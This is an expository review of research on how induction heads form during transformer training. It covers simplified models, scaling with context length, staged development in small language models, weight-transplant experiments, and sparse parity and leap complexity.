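In Muşat and colleagues' task, items and labels are random vectors. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped, so a head can learn which label belongs to which item. The network receives N item-label pairs and one of the items again, and has to output the matching label. The loss is the squared error on that answer alone.

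The network has two layers of one head each, followed by an output layer. Each head has a single merged query-key matrix and no value or output weights. It appends what it collects to the vector at each position instead of adding it. When items and labels are 32 numbers each, the network has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that only 19 independent numbers change during training: three in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output layer.

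The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way produces data that is just as likely as the original, so the average gradient cannot favour any direction. A block of weights can then do little more than compare one kind of vector with another, with a single adjustable strength. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and the data has this symmetry. In a run with ordinary batches, the final weights had the predicted structure.

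Only three of the 19 numbers end up large, and together they form an induction circuit:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it (the previous-token step).
- β makes the queried item attend to positions where the first layer has collected the same item (matching).
- γ sends what the second layer collects to the output (the output step, called copying in the earlier sections).

When the researchers trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. They also trained a more standard two-layer transformer with separate query, key, value and output weights. Its finished weights showed the same three patterns, but that run gives no evidence about the order in which they formed.

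### Output first, then matching, then the previous token

Suppose the queried item belongs to the last pair. At the start, the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of what the second layer collects, and γ grows at the rate 1/N. γ passes ½ after about 0.7 N units of time and levels off near 1, where the network outputs the plain average of its context, which is a poor answer but better than outputting zero.

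The slope for β contains two small factors. The trace that β can match has a strength of only 1/(2N − 1). And because the correct label starts with only 1/(2N) of the attention, raising its score a little increases its share by only about 1/(2N) as much. At the start of training, β therefore grows at the rate

β′ ≈ 2γ × 1/(2N) × 1/(2N − 1) ≈ γ / (2N²)

so it needs a time of order N². The previous-token step depends on β in turn, because sharpening the first layer's attention is useless until the second layer matches on the result. While the first layer's attention is still spread thinly, α grows at the rate β × β′.

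Muşat and colleagues prove that for large N the three numbers always pass ½ in the order γ, β, α. γ takes a time proportional to N, while β and α each take a time proportional to N². The table is an illustration, not a result from the paper, and shows an approximate numerical solution of their equations for N = 16. The first layer's attention in the table is from the correct label to the item before it.

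| Time | γ | β | α | First layer: attention to the right item | Second layer: attention to the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.98 |
| 260 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.97 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5% | 3.3% | 0.97 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 17% | 4% | 0.94 |
| 630 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 75% | 37% | 0.09 |

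The paper counts an induction head as having emerged once all three numbers have reached ½, which happens here at time 450. At that point the second layer's attention is still almost even, and the loss is still on its plateau. The loss drops at about time 600, over only some 30 units of time. The theorem is therefore about when the parts start to grow, not when the circuit works, although in this example the drop also comes at a time of order N², about 2.5 N².

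Muşat and colleagues say that a strong gradient makes α grow quickly once the other two are in place, but their proof shows only that this last stage takes at most order N² time. In the example, α needs about 190 units to follow β past ½, not much less than the 250 that β needed after γ. The previous-token step is fast only near the end. While the first layer's attention is spread thinly, α and β both grow at rates proportional to e^α, so growth in α speeds up both.

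### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about the order needs stronger assumptions than the one about the 19 numbers:

- Only α, β and γ can change, and all three start at zero.
- Training follows gradient flow on the whole data distribution, so there is no random error in the steps.
- All items, labels and position vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. A comparison then gives exactly 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but the vectors need at least 2N numbers each.
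- The queried item always belongs to the last pair.
- No position attends to itself, which is unusual in practice but simplifies the proof.

The fourth assumption removes the complication that the untrained first layer passes A on to every later position. In "A 0 B 1 A", A makes up all of what position 2 collects, half of what position 3 collects and a third of what position 4 collects. The correct label, at position 2, still has the strongest trace of A, but the later positions have one too. The network can't use the fact that the answer is always in the same place, because the random position vectors don't reveal where a token is in the sequence.

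Simplifying the heads may matter more than any of these assumptions. The simplified heads pass on whatever they attend to without loss. In a real transformer, the average has to go through value and output weights that also start small, and if those weights started at exactly zero, no signal would get through. Separate query and key weights would also stay at zero if they all started there. Muşat and colleagues show that a head doesn't need a useful attention pattern to pass on a useful signal, but a real head still needs its random starting weights to carry that signal.

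The researchers confirmed the N² law in experiments that used the same three-number model, zero start, perpendicular inputs and last-pair rule. The experiments therefore check the calculation but don't show whether the law holds without these assumptions.

### When a simpler strategy helps and when it delays

At first, an even average of the context is useful only if it rules out some possible answers. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention network with an MLP as its final classifier, using plain SGD to train all the weights together. Each sequence contained eight of the 32 possible labels. The network first learned slowly to pick one of the labels present, which raises accuracy from about 3 per cent towards 12.5 per cent, and then its accuracy jumped.

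Reddy followed four progress measures across six runs. Two changed early: how often the network predicted a label from the context, and how much the final position attended to labels in general. The other two, attention to the previous token in the first layer and to the correct label in the second, rose only at the jump.

To find out which early change the circuit needed, Reddy replaced the two heads with three adjustable attention strengths and kept the classifier. Removing the preference for labels over items made no difference. Reddy then prevented the slow phase by putting every possible label in each sequence, so that picking a label from the sequence was no better than guessing. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the others converged slowly to a worse one. The full network also became unreliable.

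A further three-parameter model explains why. It has one number each for the previous-token step, matching and the output step, which correspond to α, β and γ above. If there are L possible labels and N of them appear in the context, the starting slope for the output step has the size

(L − N) / (L × (2N + 1))

For 32 labels with eight in the context, this is 0.044. If all the labels appear in the context, it is zero, and the starting point becomes a saddle from which one path leads to the circuit and another to the worse solution. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, each sequence has new label vectors, so the context always narrows down the answer and γ gets an initial signal.

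In Reddy's experiments, learning a simple strategy first helps the circuit form. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a case where it seems to hinder the circuit's formation. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences drawn from an alphabet of two or three symbols. Each sequence had its own random table giving the probability of each next symbol, given the current one.

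Suppose the sequence so far is "b a b a b b a b a". Counting single symbols gives five b's out of nine, or a probability of about 0.56 that b comes next. Counting pairs is better, because the sequence ends in a and all three earlier a's were followed by b. The probability of b is then (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, using the small-sample correction that is optimal in this task. An induction circuit can compute these pair counts by attending to every symbol that followed an earlier a.

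The transformers first predicted all symbols with equal probability, then used single-symbol counts, and finally switched abruptly to pair counts. To test whether the middle stage was useful, Edelman and colleagues trained other transformers on sequences in which single-symbol counts carried no information. These transformers learned much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The researchers suggest that the simpler solution may delay the better one. Changing the data could also have made the task easier in other ways.

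The important factor seems to be whether the simple strategy uses its parts in the same way as the circuit. Picking a label from the context trains the output step, which the circuit also needs. In the simplified model that Edelman and colleagues analysed, counting single symbols requires the first layer to attend to the current position and the second to attend evenly, and the circuit needs neither. But that model spends little or no time at the single-symbol stage, so it doesn't fully explain the plateau in the transformers.

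A simple strategy can also delay the circuit by reducing the remaining loss. In their 2026 follow-up, Musat and colleagues consider a network that has memorised which token usually follows which. The network learns this first because it is easiest. After that, the circuit gets a gradient only from cases that memorisation doesn't predict correctly. If a share r of the tokens are too rare to memorise, and the common ones are followed by something other than their usual successor a fraction v of the time, the gradient shrinks to r + (1 − r)v of its former size. With r = 0.2 and v = 0.1, 28 per cent of it remains.

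### Which results come from ordinary training

Several proofs that transformers can learn induction analyze training one part at a time, with the rest held fixed. They show that gradient descent can find each part this way, but the researchers chose the order, so the proofs don't show that ordinary training would follow it.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which, as Edelman and colleagues describe it, all sequences share the same statistics for which token follows which, except after certain trigger tokens. The token after a trigger is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences. Bietti and colleagues show that three gradient steps can build the induction circuit, one for the output weights and then one for the key weights of each attention layer. When they trained everything together, the network learned the shared statistics faster than the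 induction circuit.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, explain how the first layer finds the right token to attend to. In their tasks, each token depends on a particular earlier one, which the network has to discover. They prove that the first layer's gradient measures how strongly each pair of tokens is statistically related. Indirect relations are weaker than direct ones, so the largest entries in the gradient correspond to the true dependencies. When each token depends on the one before it, the first layer therefore learns a previous-token head. Muşat and colleagues also describe the training in this paper as staged, and say the same of *Unveiling Induction Heads*, in which Chen, Sheen and colleagues study tokens that depend on several earlier ones.

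The proof by Edelman and colleagues uses two gradient steps. The first step moves the second layer towards matching, while the first layer's gradient mostly favours the current position. Attending one position back becomes the strongest option only at the second step. To prove that two steps are enough, they switch to specially chosen hard sequences before the second step. In ordinary training, their simplified model also learned the second layer first, but they call the evidence from full transformers less clear.

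In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) analyse joint training on a similar task with ten symbols. A rough calculation gives a saddle, because the first nonzero term in the loss is the product of the previous-token step and matching. A more careful calculation gives a small slope for each part alone. Matching gets its slope from the same leak as in the model of Muşat and colleagues. The previous-token step gets its slope because, in the random sequences, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to equal the one before the current symbol. A head that attends one position back can therefore improve the prediction directly, though only very slightly.

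To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a randomly drawn one, which removed the quirk. Matching still grew in proportion to time. The previous-token step, which had also grown in proportion to time before the change, now grew with the square of time, as expected if its growth depends on matching forming first.

| Work | How training works | Order |
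|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Three numbers together, from zero | Output, matching, previous token |
| Reddy | All weights together | Output, then both attention steps at the jump |
| Gibson and colleagues | All parameters together | Both attention steps start at once, matching grows faster |
| Edelman and colleagues, proof | Two steps, with different data in the second | Matching, previous token |
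| Bietti and colleagues, proof | One set of weights at a time | Output, then the two attention layers |
| Nichani, Damian and Lee | In stages | Set by the researchers |

Evidence from joint training supports the output step forming first more strongly than it supports the rest of the order. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports the same lag of attention behind the output layer in a small transformer trained on a different task, recognising strings from a formal language. The evidence that the matching step forms before the previous-token step comes mainly from simplified models, and in Reddy's full network the two appear together.

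The first layer may also change abruptly by itself, which the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues did not test. Lavie and colleagues trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token, giving it the correct output at every position. With softmax, the loss dropped sharply once the training set reached about 300 sequences, whereas with linear attention the previous-token pattern emerged gradually. But their theory describes which attention pattern a given amount of data favours, not how the pattern develops during training. They also point out that a formation time proportional to the context length or its square doesn't prove a true phase transition, because a gradual change can follow the same law. Barez and colleagues consider the link between saddle points and attention-head specialisation not yet fully established for realistic transformers.

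### Do longer contexts slow the circuit down?

According to the N² law, the circuit takes four times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models, where the circuit needed fewer updates when the texts were longer. The two results come from quite different kinds of training, and at least four differences could help explain the discrepancy.

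How much a longer context slows formation depends on what the extra context contains. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, a longer sequence has more distractors but still only one relevant pair, whereas a longer ordinary text also contains more repetitions. In the 2026 follow-up, the circuit's gradient grows in proportion to how often the relevant pair occurs, provided the number of occurrences is much smaller than the context length. In the ten-symbol task of Gibson and colleagues, a longer sequence contains more examples of every transition, so the useful positions keep roughly the same share of the second layer's attention. This removes one of the two factors of 1/N, and the predicted formation time is proportional to N / log N. Formation should then take about 3.2 times as long with 1,024 tokens as with 256, compared with 16 times as long under the N² law.

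*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found both effects in one experiment, in which a transformer predicts how a grid of coloured cells will change. Showing the transformer more of the earlier steps shortened the plateau up to a point, because the extra steps contained more information about the rule. Beyond that point, adding more steps made the plateau longer.

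Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation for language models, since by itself it did not significantly change when induction heads began to form.

**How many predictions count.** Muşat and colleagues train on one answer per sequence, given after the whole context. A language model predicts every token, so a text of 2,048 tokens also includes predictions from the first 20 tokens, where an untrained head's average is far less diluted. When Gibson and colleagues include these early predictions, they calculate a time proportional to 2N / (log N)², which is about 2.6 times as long for 1,024 tokens as for 256. The time still increases with length, so the early predictions reduce the conflict but don't remove it.

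**Noise and the optimiser.** In real training, extra tokens in each update can make the gradient more accurate, whereas gradient flow on the whole data distribution has no noise to reduce. Noise doesn't account for everything, because by the fitted law of Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the text length and halving the batch still reduces the number of updates by about 16 per cent, with the same number of tokens per update. The N² law comes entirely from small gradients, and Adam partly compensates for those by enlarging the steps. Gibson and colleagues found that their scaling held for plain SGD with a simple form of position encoding, but not for more sophisticated optimisers and encodings.

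**Updates or tokens.** At a fixed batch size, each update processes more tokens when the texts are longer. When training is measured in tokens, longer texts require more of it in the language models, as the theory predicts, but the increase is much smaller. By the same fitted law, doubling the text length raises the number of tokens needed by about 30 per cent. The N² law predicts eight times as many tokens, because training takes four times as many updates and each update processes sequences twice as long.

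## Whether each part is useless alone in natural-language training

Singh and colleagues only presumed that neither head of an induction circuit helps without the other. This is true by design in their labelling task, because knowing which token came before a label is useless until another head can match on it. In ordinary text, a previous-token head can help by itself. Suppose a model with a small vocabulary splits "Python" into "P", "y", "th" and "on". Far fewer tokens can follow "P" and "y" together than can follow "y" alone. If taking the "P" into account raises the probability of "th" from 0.02 to 0.40, the loss at that position falls by about 3 nats, without any induction head.

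Even a very small benefit of this kind would change the mathematics of the two-weight model. As an illustration (not a published result), let the previous-token head, with strength a, also lower the loss slightly by itself:

L = ½(1 − ab)² + 0.01(1 − a)²

Finishing a alone now lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.50, while finishing b alone still doesn't lower it. When both weights are zero, the slope for a is now −0.02, so that point is no longer a saddle point. As a grows, it gives b a slope as well, and both reach about 0.5 after 4.1 units of time. The original model takes the same time when both weights start at 0.01. A direct benefit worth 2 per cent of the total loss, for only one of the two parts, can therefore replace small random starting weights that happen to be favourable.

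### The order of events in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer language model with eight heads per layer, no MLPs and 3.4 million weights on about 5 billion tokens of ordinary text. Training took 50,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every ten steps, often enough to see what comes before induction.

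The researchers divided the training run into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how many independent ways of changing the weights would raise the loss. At a minimum of the loss, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the coefficient, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A low value indicates a simple solution that leaves many weights free to vary. To estimate the coefficient, they let the weights wander randomly near their current values and recorded how much the loss rose on average. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing.

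| Steps | Fall in loss (nats) | Change in the coefficient | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | 1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | 0.18 | −1.6 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | 0.40 | +8.6 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning rises |
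| 17,000–50,000 | 0.34 | +1.8 | No clear new mechanism |

The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum, which a network mid-training has not reached, and the stage boundaries depend on choices such as how much to smooth the curve. However, the first four stages appeared in all five runs that the researchers compared, each with different starting weights and data order.

The previous-token heads developed partly outside the third stage. Some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token in the second stage, and the two heads that later joined the circuit kept improving during the fourth. The prefix-matching scores of the future induction heads, by contrast, rose only in the fourth stage. So for about 2,000 steps, training strengthened the previous-token heads while no head yet showed induction behaviour.

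The loss fell throughout, with no plateau before both heads appeared. That alone does not show that the previous-token heads were useful, because the other 14 heads were learning at the same time. Better evidence comes from a one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison. It began to predict common sequences of several tokens at step 900, as did the two-layer model. At that step, both models also began to depend on their position vectors. Before then, setting these vectors to zero had made almost no difference. A one-layer model of this kind does not form an induction circuit, so it must have been using positions for something else, probably to predict from several recent tokens.

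We can learn less about the circuit from the local learning coefficient itself. Hoogland and colleagues mention that its fall in the third stage could be a sign that the heads were starting to work together. But the coefficient also fell in the one-layer model, between steps 400 and 900, so a fall can have other causes.

The connection between the layers began to form earlier than the attention patterns. The researchers multiplied the weights that write a first-layer head's output by the weights that a second-layer head uses to match its keys, then compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. A product that is large relative to its factors means that the second head reads from directions that the first head writes to. The future induction heads began to read from first-layer heads near step 900, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. Later they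 kept their connections to the previous-token heads, while their connections to other first-layer heads weakened. Hoogland and colleagues describe this as laying the foundations of the circuit in advance. The early connections may also have helped with common phrases at first.

### What the heads did before induction

In a companion study of the same model, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tested individual heads before and after the circuit formed. They replaced a head's output with its average value, then searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They sorted these predictions into repeated patterns, matching brackets, and common phrases, including phrases with gaps such as "prevent … from".

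At the end of training, the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads mattered most for repeated patterns. At step 8,500, just before the prefix-matching scores rose, these four heads were helping predict simple phrases. The published examples come from another first-layer head, which at that point helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" and later specialised in brackets.

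This is direct evidence against the premise. However, Wang and colleagues selected the predictions that each head affected most, so the test shows what a head was used for, not how much it lowered the average loss. Replacing a first-layer head's output also changes the second layer's input, so some of the benefit may have passed through second-layer heads that were also predicting phrases. Either way, the previous-token heads had a use before the model could do induction.

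Wang and colleagues also measured the local learning coefficient of one head at a time by varying only that head's weights. They did this once on ordinary text and once with a trained one-layer model's predictions as the target, which limits the measurement to the simple phrases such a model can learn. The two measurements were similar early in training but separated from about the third stage, when the heads' weights began to hold relatively less information about simple phrases. The previous-token and induction heads had some of the largest relative declines. This agrees with the ablations, although the researchers trust the ranking of such estimates more than their exact values.

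A phrase head could plausibly become a previous-token head. To help predict "th" after "P" and "y", it must read from the previous position and write a vector that depends on whether the token there was "P". An induction head needs something similar, a vector at each position that identifies the previous token. That vector can take almost any form, because the induction head's query and key weights can adapt to it. But a head that has learned only phrases may write nearly the same vector for two tokens with similar continuations, and exact matching requires vectors that distinguish them. The head would then have to change further, which may be one reason the previous-token heads continued to change after the induction heads had started to form.

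A head that gives up an earlier function could raise the loss, but in this model other heads could take over that function. At step 8,500, a first-layer head was helping to predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head did this, and the first-layer head helped with "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago". The average loss fell during this reorganisation, so there is no sign of a loss barrier, although an average over a whole stage could hide a small rise that came from a single head.

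The same model contains a second two-layer mechanism that reuses heads that had an earlier function. Wang and colleagues found that some first-layer phrase heads later supported a second-layer head that closes brackets. They tested this by altering the first-layer heads' output only where it fed into the bracket head. With nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time the other measurements suggested a change of function. With simple brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.

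The two induction heads also formed at different times, one several thousand steps before the other. The later head, which came to specialise partly in computer code, could develop in a model that already had working previous-token heads and another induction head.

A larger model shows a hint of similar behaviour. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* follows the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, a model with a billion weights, and measures how varied the head's output is across random test sequences. The effective number of independent output directions rose from 2.6 after 0.13 billion training tokens to 27 after 0.54 billion. At the later point, the head still gave the token that induction would select only a fifth of the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly. After 6.3 billion tokens, it gave that token 172 times the even share. The head evidently did some kind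 of varied computation before it did induction, but the measurement does not show whether that computation improved any predictions.

### How much of a head start each part provides

Fittschen and colleagues tested what selected parts of a trained model contribute without the rest of it. They trained a 12-layer model, the donor, on 100 million words of English and copied the selected parts into a network with random weights. They gave the new network a fresh tokenizer and token vectors, so that it could not reuse the donor's vocabulary, and trained it on another 30 million words. In the reverse test, they started from the full donor and replaced the selected parts with random weights before the same further training.

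They compared the resulting perplexities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. In a closely related comparison, a network that started from random weights alone reached a perplexity of about 88 after 30 million words, and one that started from the donor reached about 71, a difference in loss of 0.22 nats. The table gives each network's share of the full donor's advantage as a percentage. "First layer" includes all 12 of its heads and its MLP.

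| Heads selected | Copied: heads only | Copied: heads and first layer | Randomised: heads only | Randomised: heads and first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 100 | 30 |
| Previous-token (two) | 31 | 64 | 87 | 28 |
| Induction (four) | 19 | 39 | 71 | 14 |
| Previous-token and induction (six) | 15 | 79 | 59 | 6 |
| Random (six) | −12 | 37 | 97 | 28 |

These figures measure how much of a head start the copied parts give a network, not how useful the parts are when first copied. A network without any copied parts forms its own induction circuit after roughly 15 to 30 million words, so every network in the table had time to build much of what it lacked. The 64 per cent for the previous-token heads therefore does not mean that those heads alone provide 64 per cent of the circuit's benefit. They may have lowered the loss directly or allowed the network to learn the rest of the circuit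 sooner.

This experiment can't measure how far the parts depend on each other, because the model keeps training after they are copied. Compared with copying the first layer alone, adding the previous-token heads gains 50 percentage points and adding the induction heads gains 25. Adding both gains 65, which is less than the sum of 75. If nothing else were learned after copying, parts that work only together should gain more than that sum. Here the model can learn whichever part wasn't copied, so copying the second part saves less time.

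Six random heads from the same layers, copied along with the first layer as a control, bring the share to 37 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the four induction heads. Induction heads without their previous-token heads thus give no clear advantage over arbitrary trained heads, though the comparison is not exact because the numbers of heads differ. The two previous-token heads do much better than either group. This is expected if the previous-token head is the part that can usefully come first, but the experiment does not show which of the two possible reasons is correct.

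The result also depends on what is counted as a part. The previous-token heads depend on the first layer's MLP, and copying them without it recovers 31 per cent of the advantage instead of 64. Copying the induction heads as well, still without the MLP, lowers the figure to 15 per cent, so copying more of the circuit does not always give a better start when a component it depends on is missing.

The reverse test gives a different ranking. The donor loses only 13 percentage points when the two previous-token heads are randomised, but 29 when the four induction heads are. With the rest of the donor in place, further training seems to replace the previous-token heads fairly easily, perhaps because other heads already do part of their work. A part that is very helpful to a network with little else can therefore be easy to replace in a nearly complete one.

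Copied weights could also carry some knowledge of English, which would exaggerate the value of the circuit. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues tested the circuit they had written by hand, which recovered 102 per cent of the donor's advantage. The mechanism alone is therefore enough to explain the head start. The advantage is temporary, as expected, because every network soon learns the mechanism. The best English donors lowered perplexity by 45 per cent after 10 million words of further training, but only by about 1 per cent after 300 million.

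Another donor was trained on an artificial language of brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one but pairs of different types may cross. It developed a few previous-token heads and no induction heads, so previous-token heads can form without an induction circuit to use them. Networks that started from this donor consistently kept one of these heads, yet they formed induction heads no earlier than networks that started from random weights. A single previous-token head was evidently not enough to make the circuit form earlier, although the two donors differ in many other ways, and the bracket donor may lack the first-layer machinery that the rest of the circuit needs.

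### Heads that leave the circuit

A head can also stop doing induction and take on another function. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares the induction heads that pass a threshold when the circuit first appears with those that pass it at the end of training. It measures overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The overlap is 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE, which has seven billion weights, one billion of them active. In OLMo 1B, the overlap is low only because new heads joined. The other two models also lost strong early heads.

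Ablations show that some heads that left the induction group stopped contributing. When the circuit formed in Pythia 1B, removing three such heads reduced accuracy on repeated random patterns by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing the same three did not reduce accuracy. They had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text regardless of what follows.

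Two of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads later became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. On "a b c a b", such a head attends from position 5 to position 2. Removing one of the two at the end of training still lowered accuracy on repeated patterns by 3.1 percentage points. Removing a different head, which had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never an induction head, lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The model's accuracy on this test was only 4 to 5 per cent before any head was removed, so these losses are large in relative terms, but they are based on few correct answers.

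Unlike the standard induction circuit, the second kind, in which heads compose through the queries, needs a duplicate-token head to find the earlier copy. The ablations therefore suggest that OLMoE relies at least partly on the second kind. If so, testing only previous-token and induction heads would miss a part that the model needs. It would also be a mistake to infer how the circuit formed from the heads it contains at the end of training.

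This evidence comes from one training run per model, and only OLMoE showed the change from induction head to duplicate-token head. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads, so its public checkpoints cannot show whether the duplicate-token heads were useful before the circuit existed.

### How much of the circuit had an earlier use

In natural-language training, the best-supported case of reuse is the previous-token head. Attending to the previous token and passing on its identity both help with common phrases. The heads that became induction heads were also useful earlier, but completing a phrase does not require comparing the current token with the previous-token information stored at earlier positions. None of these experiments found an independent use for that comparison. But if the previous-token head already exists, the comparison does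 not need an independent use, because even a weak match can lower the loss. Gradient descent then has something closer to a slope to follow, instead of the flat region where both parts are missing.

This order seems to contradict the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, in which the output step grows first, then matching, then the previous-token step. One reason for the difference is that their task offers no reward for predicting phrases. Another is that they tracked the strengths of the weights, while Hoogland and colleagues dated the heads mainly by their attention patterns. In the worked example with 16 pairs, the first layer's attention sharpened before the second layer's, so the previous-token head would have appeared first there too if judged by attention alone. In the language model, the second layer began to read from the first long before it showed an induction pattern, so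 its matching weights may have started to develop earlier than the stages suggest.

The circuit is easier to reach if a part is useful before the whole circuit forms, but gradient descent can form the circuit without this, as it did in Nanda's random-token experiment. When Gibson and colleagues removed the small direct benefit of the previous-token step, that step still grew, though more slowly at first.

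## How the difficulty grows with the number of parts

The induction circuit has few parts, and some of them help before the circuit is complete. A larger mechanism might have ten parts that are useless until all of them are present. In the model with multiplied weights, even three parts took far longer to grow than two. To find out how fast the difficulty rises, researchers have trained networks on tasks where they can choose the number of parts.

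### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k relevant bits. The network has to learn which bits are relevant. Suppose there are six bits and the first, third and fourth are relevant. For the input (−1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1), the label is (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1. Flipping any relevant bit flips the label, so knowing the first and third bits but not the fourth gives only a 50 per cent chance of predicting the label correctly.

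Parity is an extreme case of co-dependent parts. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a guess at the relevant bits has no correlation with the label unless it is exactly right. If ten bits are relevant, a guess with nine of them predicts the label no better than a guess with none.

Fifty bits allow 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and about 10 billion sets of ten. Each example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so a few dozen examples would in principle be enough to identify the right set of ten, and the difficulty is in the computation needed to find it.

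A lower bound shows how much computation some learners need. It applies to statistical-query learners, which never use individual examples, only averages over the data, each with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each update is an average over a batch. Any one average can distinguish at most about 1/τ² of the candidate sets from the rest, so the number of averages T must satisfy

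T / τ² ≥ order of nᵏ

With an error of 0.01, one average can test about 10,000 sets. Two averages might then be enough for the sets of three, but the sets of ten would need about a million averages. Averaging over more examples reduces the error, and 1/τ² is roughly the batch size, so the left side of the formula is roughly the total number of examples used.

The bound assumes that the bits are random and independent, and that the learner sees only the final label. It also doesn't cover methods that use individual examples. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds the relevant bits quickly. Even gradient descent can do better than the bound if its gradients are precise enough and the network has a very particular design. But researchers believe that no fast method exists if even a small share of the labels is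 wrong, and some cryptographic schemes depend on this. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), training neural networks with gradient-based methods appears to be hard even when every label is correct.

Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent comes close to the limit on small problems. They trained many kinds of network on n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. For almost every combination of settings, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The simplified transformers also needed the Adam optimiser and batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, although the growth became steeper on larger problems.

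Several observations suggest that the network was not searching at random, even though most of the loss curves had the long plateau and sudden drop that a random search could produce. In a million runs, none succeeded early by luck. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and only a little on the random choice of examples. Making the network wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas running more random searches in parallel should keep making the first success come sooner.

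The gradient contains a weak signal from the start. In a simple case that Barak and colleagues analyse, with n bits of which k are relevant, the slopes for the relevant bits differ in size from those for the irrelevant ones by about n^(−(k−1)/2). With 50 bits, the difference is about 1/350 if four are relevant and about 1/44,000,000 if ten are. Detecting it above the random error takes around n^(k−1) examples, so with 50 bits, making two more of them relevant multiplies the number of examples by about 2,500. The naive argument is therefore wrong even about parity, because there is a slope to follow, but with ten relevant bits the slope is far too small to be of practical use.

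### When partial products also count

A small change to the task can remove most of this difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four relevant inputs:

bare product: z₁z₂z₃z₄

staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both involve the same four inputs and the same final product. But in the staircase, z₁ predicts part of the answer by itself, so the network learns to use it first. The term z₁z₂ then has only one input left to learn, and learning z₂ makes z₃ easier to learn.

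Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty of such a function by its leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are arranged to make this number as small as possible. It is four for the bare product and one for the staircase. If there are d inputs in total and the leap is L, they conjecture that SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if that is more. The table applies this rule to 100 inputs, leaving out constant factors.

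| Relevant inputs | Steps if only the full product counts | Steps if the product of half of them also counts | Steps if every partial product counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 100 million | 100 |

In the first row, two parts that work only together take about as many steps as two parts that each help, so success with two parts is weak evidence of success with ten. The last row shows that ten parts are not always hard, because the difficulty depends on how many parts have to be added before the predictions next improve.

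The induction circuit seems to be on the easy side of this division. In the labelling task, copying helps alone, and then the previous-token head and the matching step have to develop together. That resembles a leap of two, the largest that is still cheap. (This is only an analogy, because Abbe and colleagues define the leap for the inputs of a function, not the parts of a circuit.)

The general rule is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for networks with two layers of weights, normally distributed inputs and a training procedure modified to make the proof possible. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network on a function that depended on 14 of its 100 inputs. The function had four terms, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of those inputs. The network learned the terms in that order, with plateaus in between.

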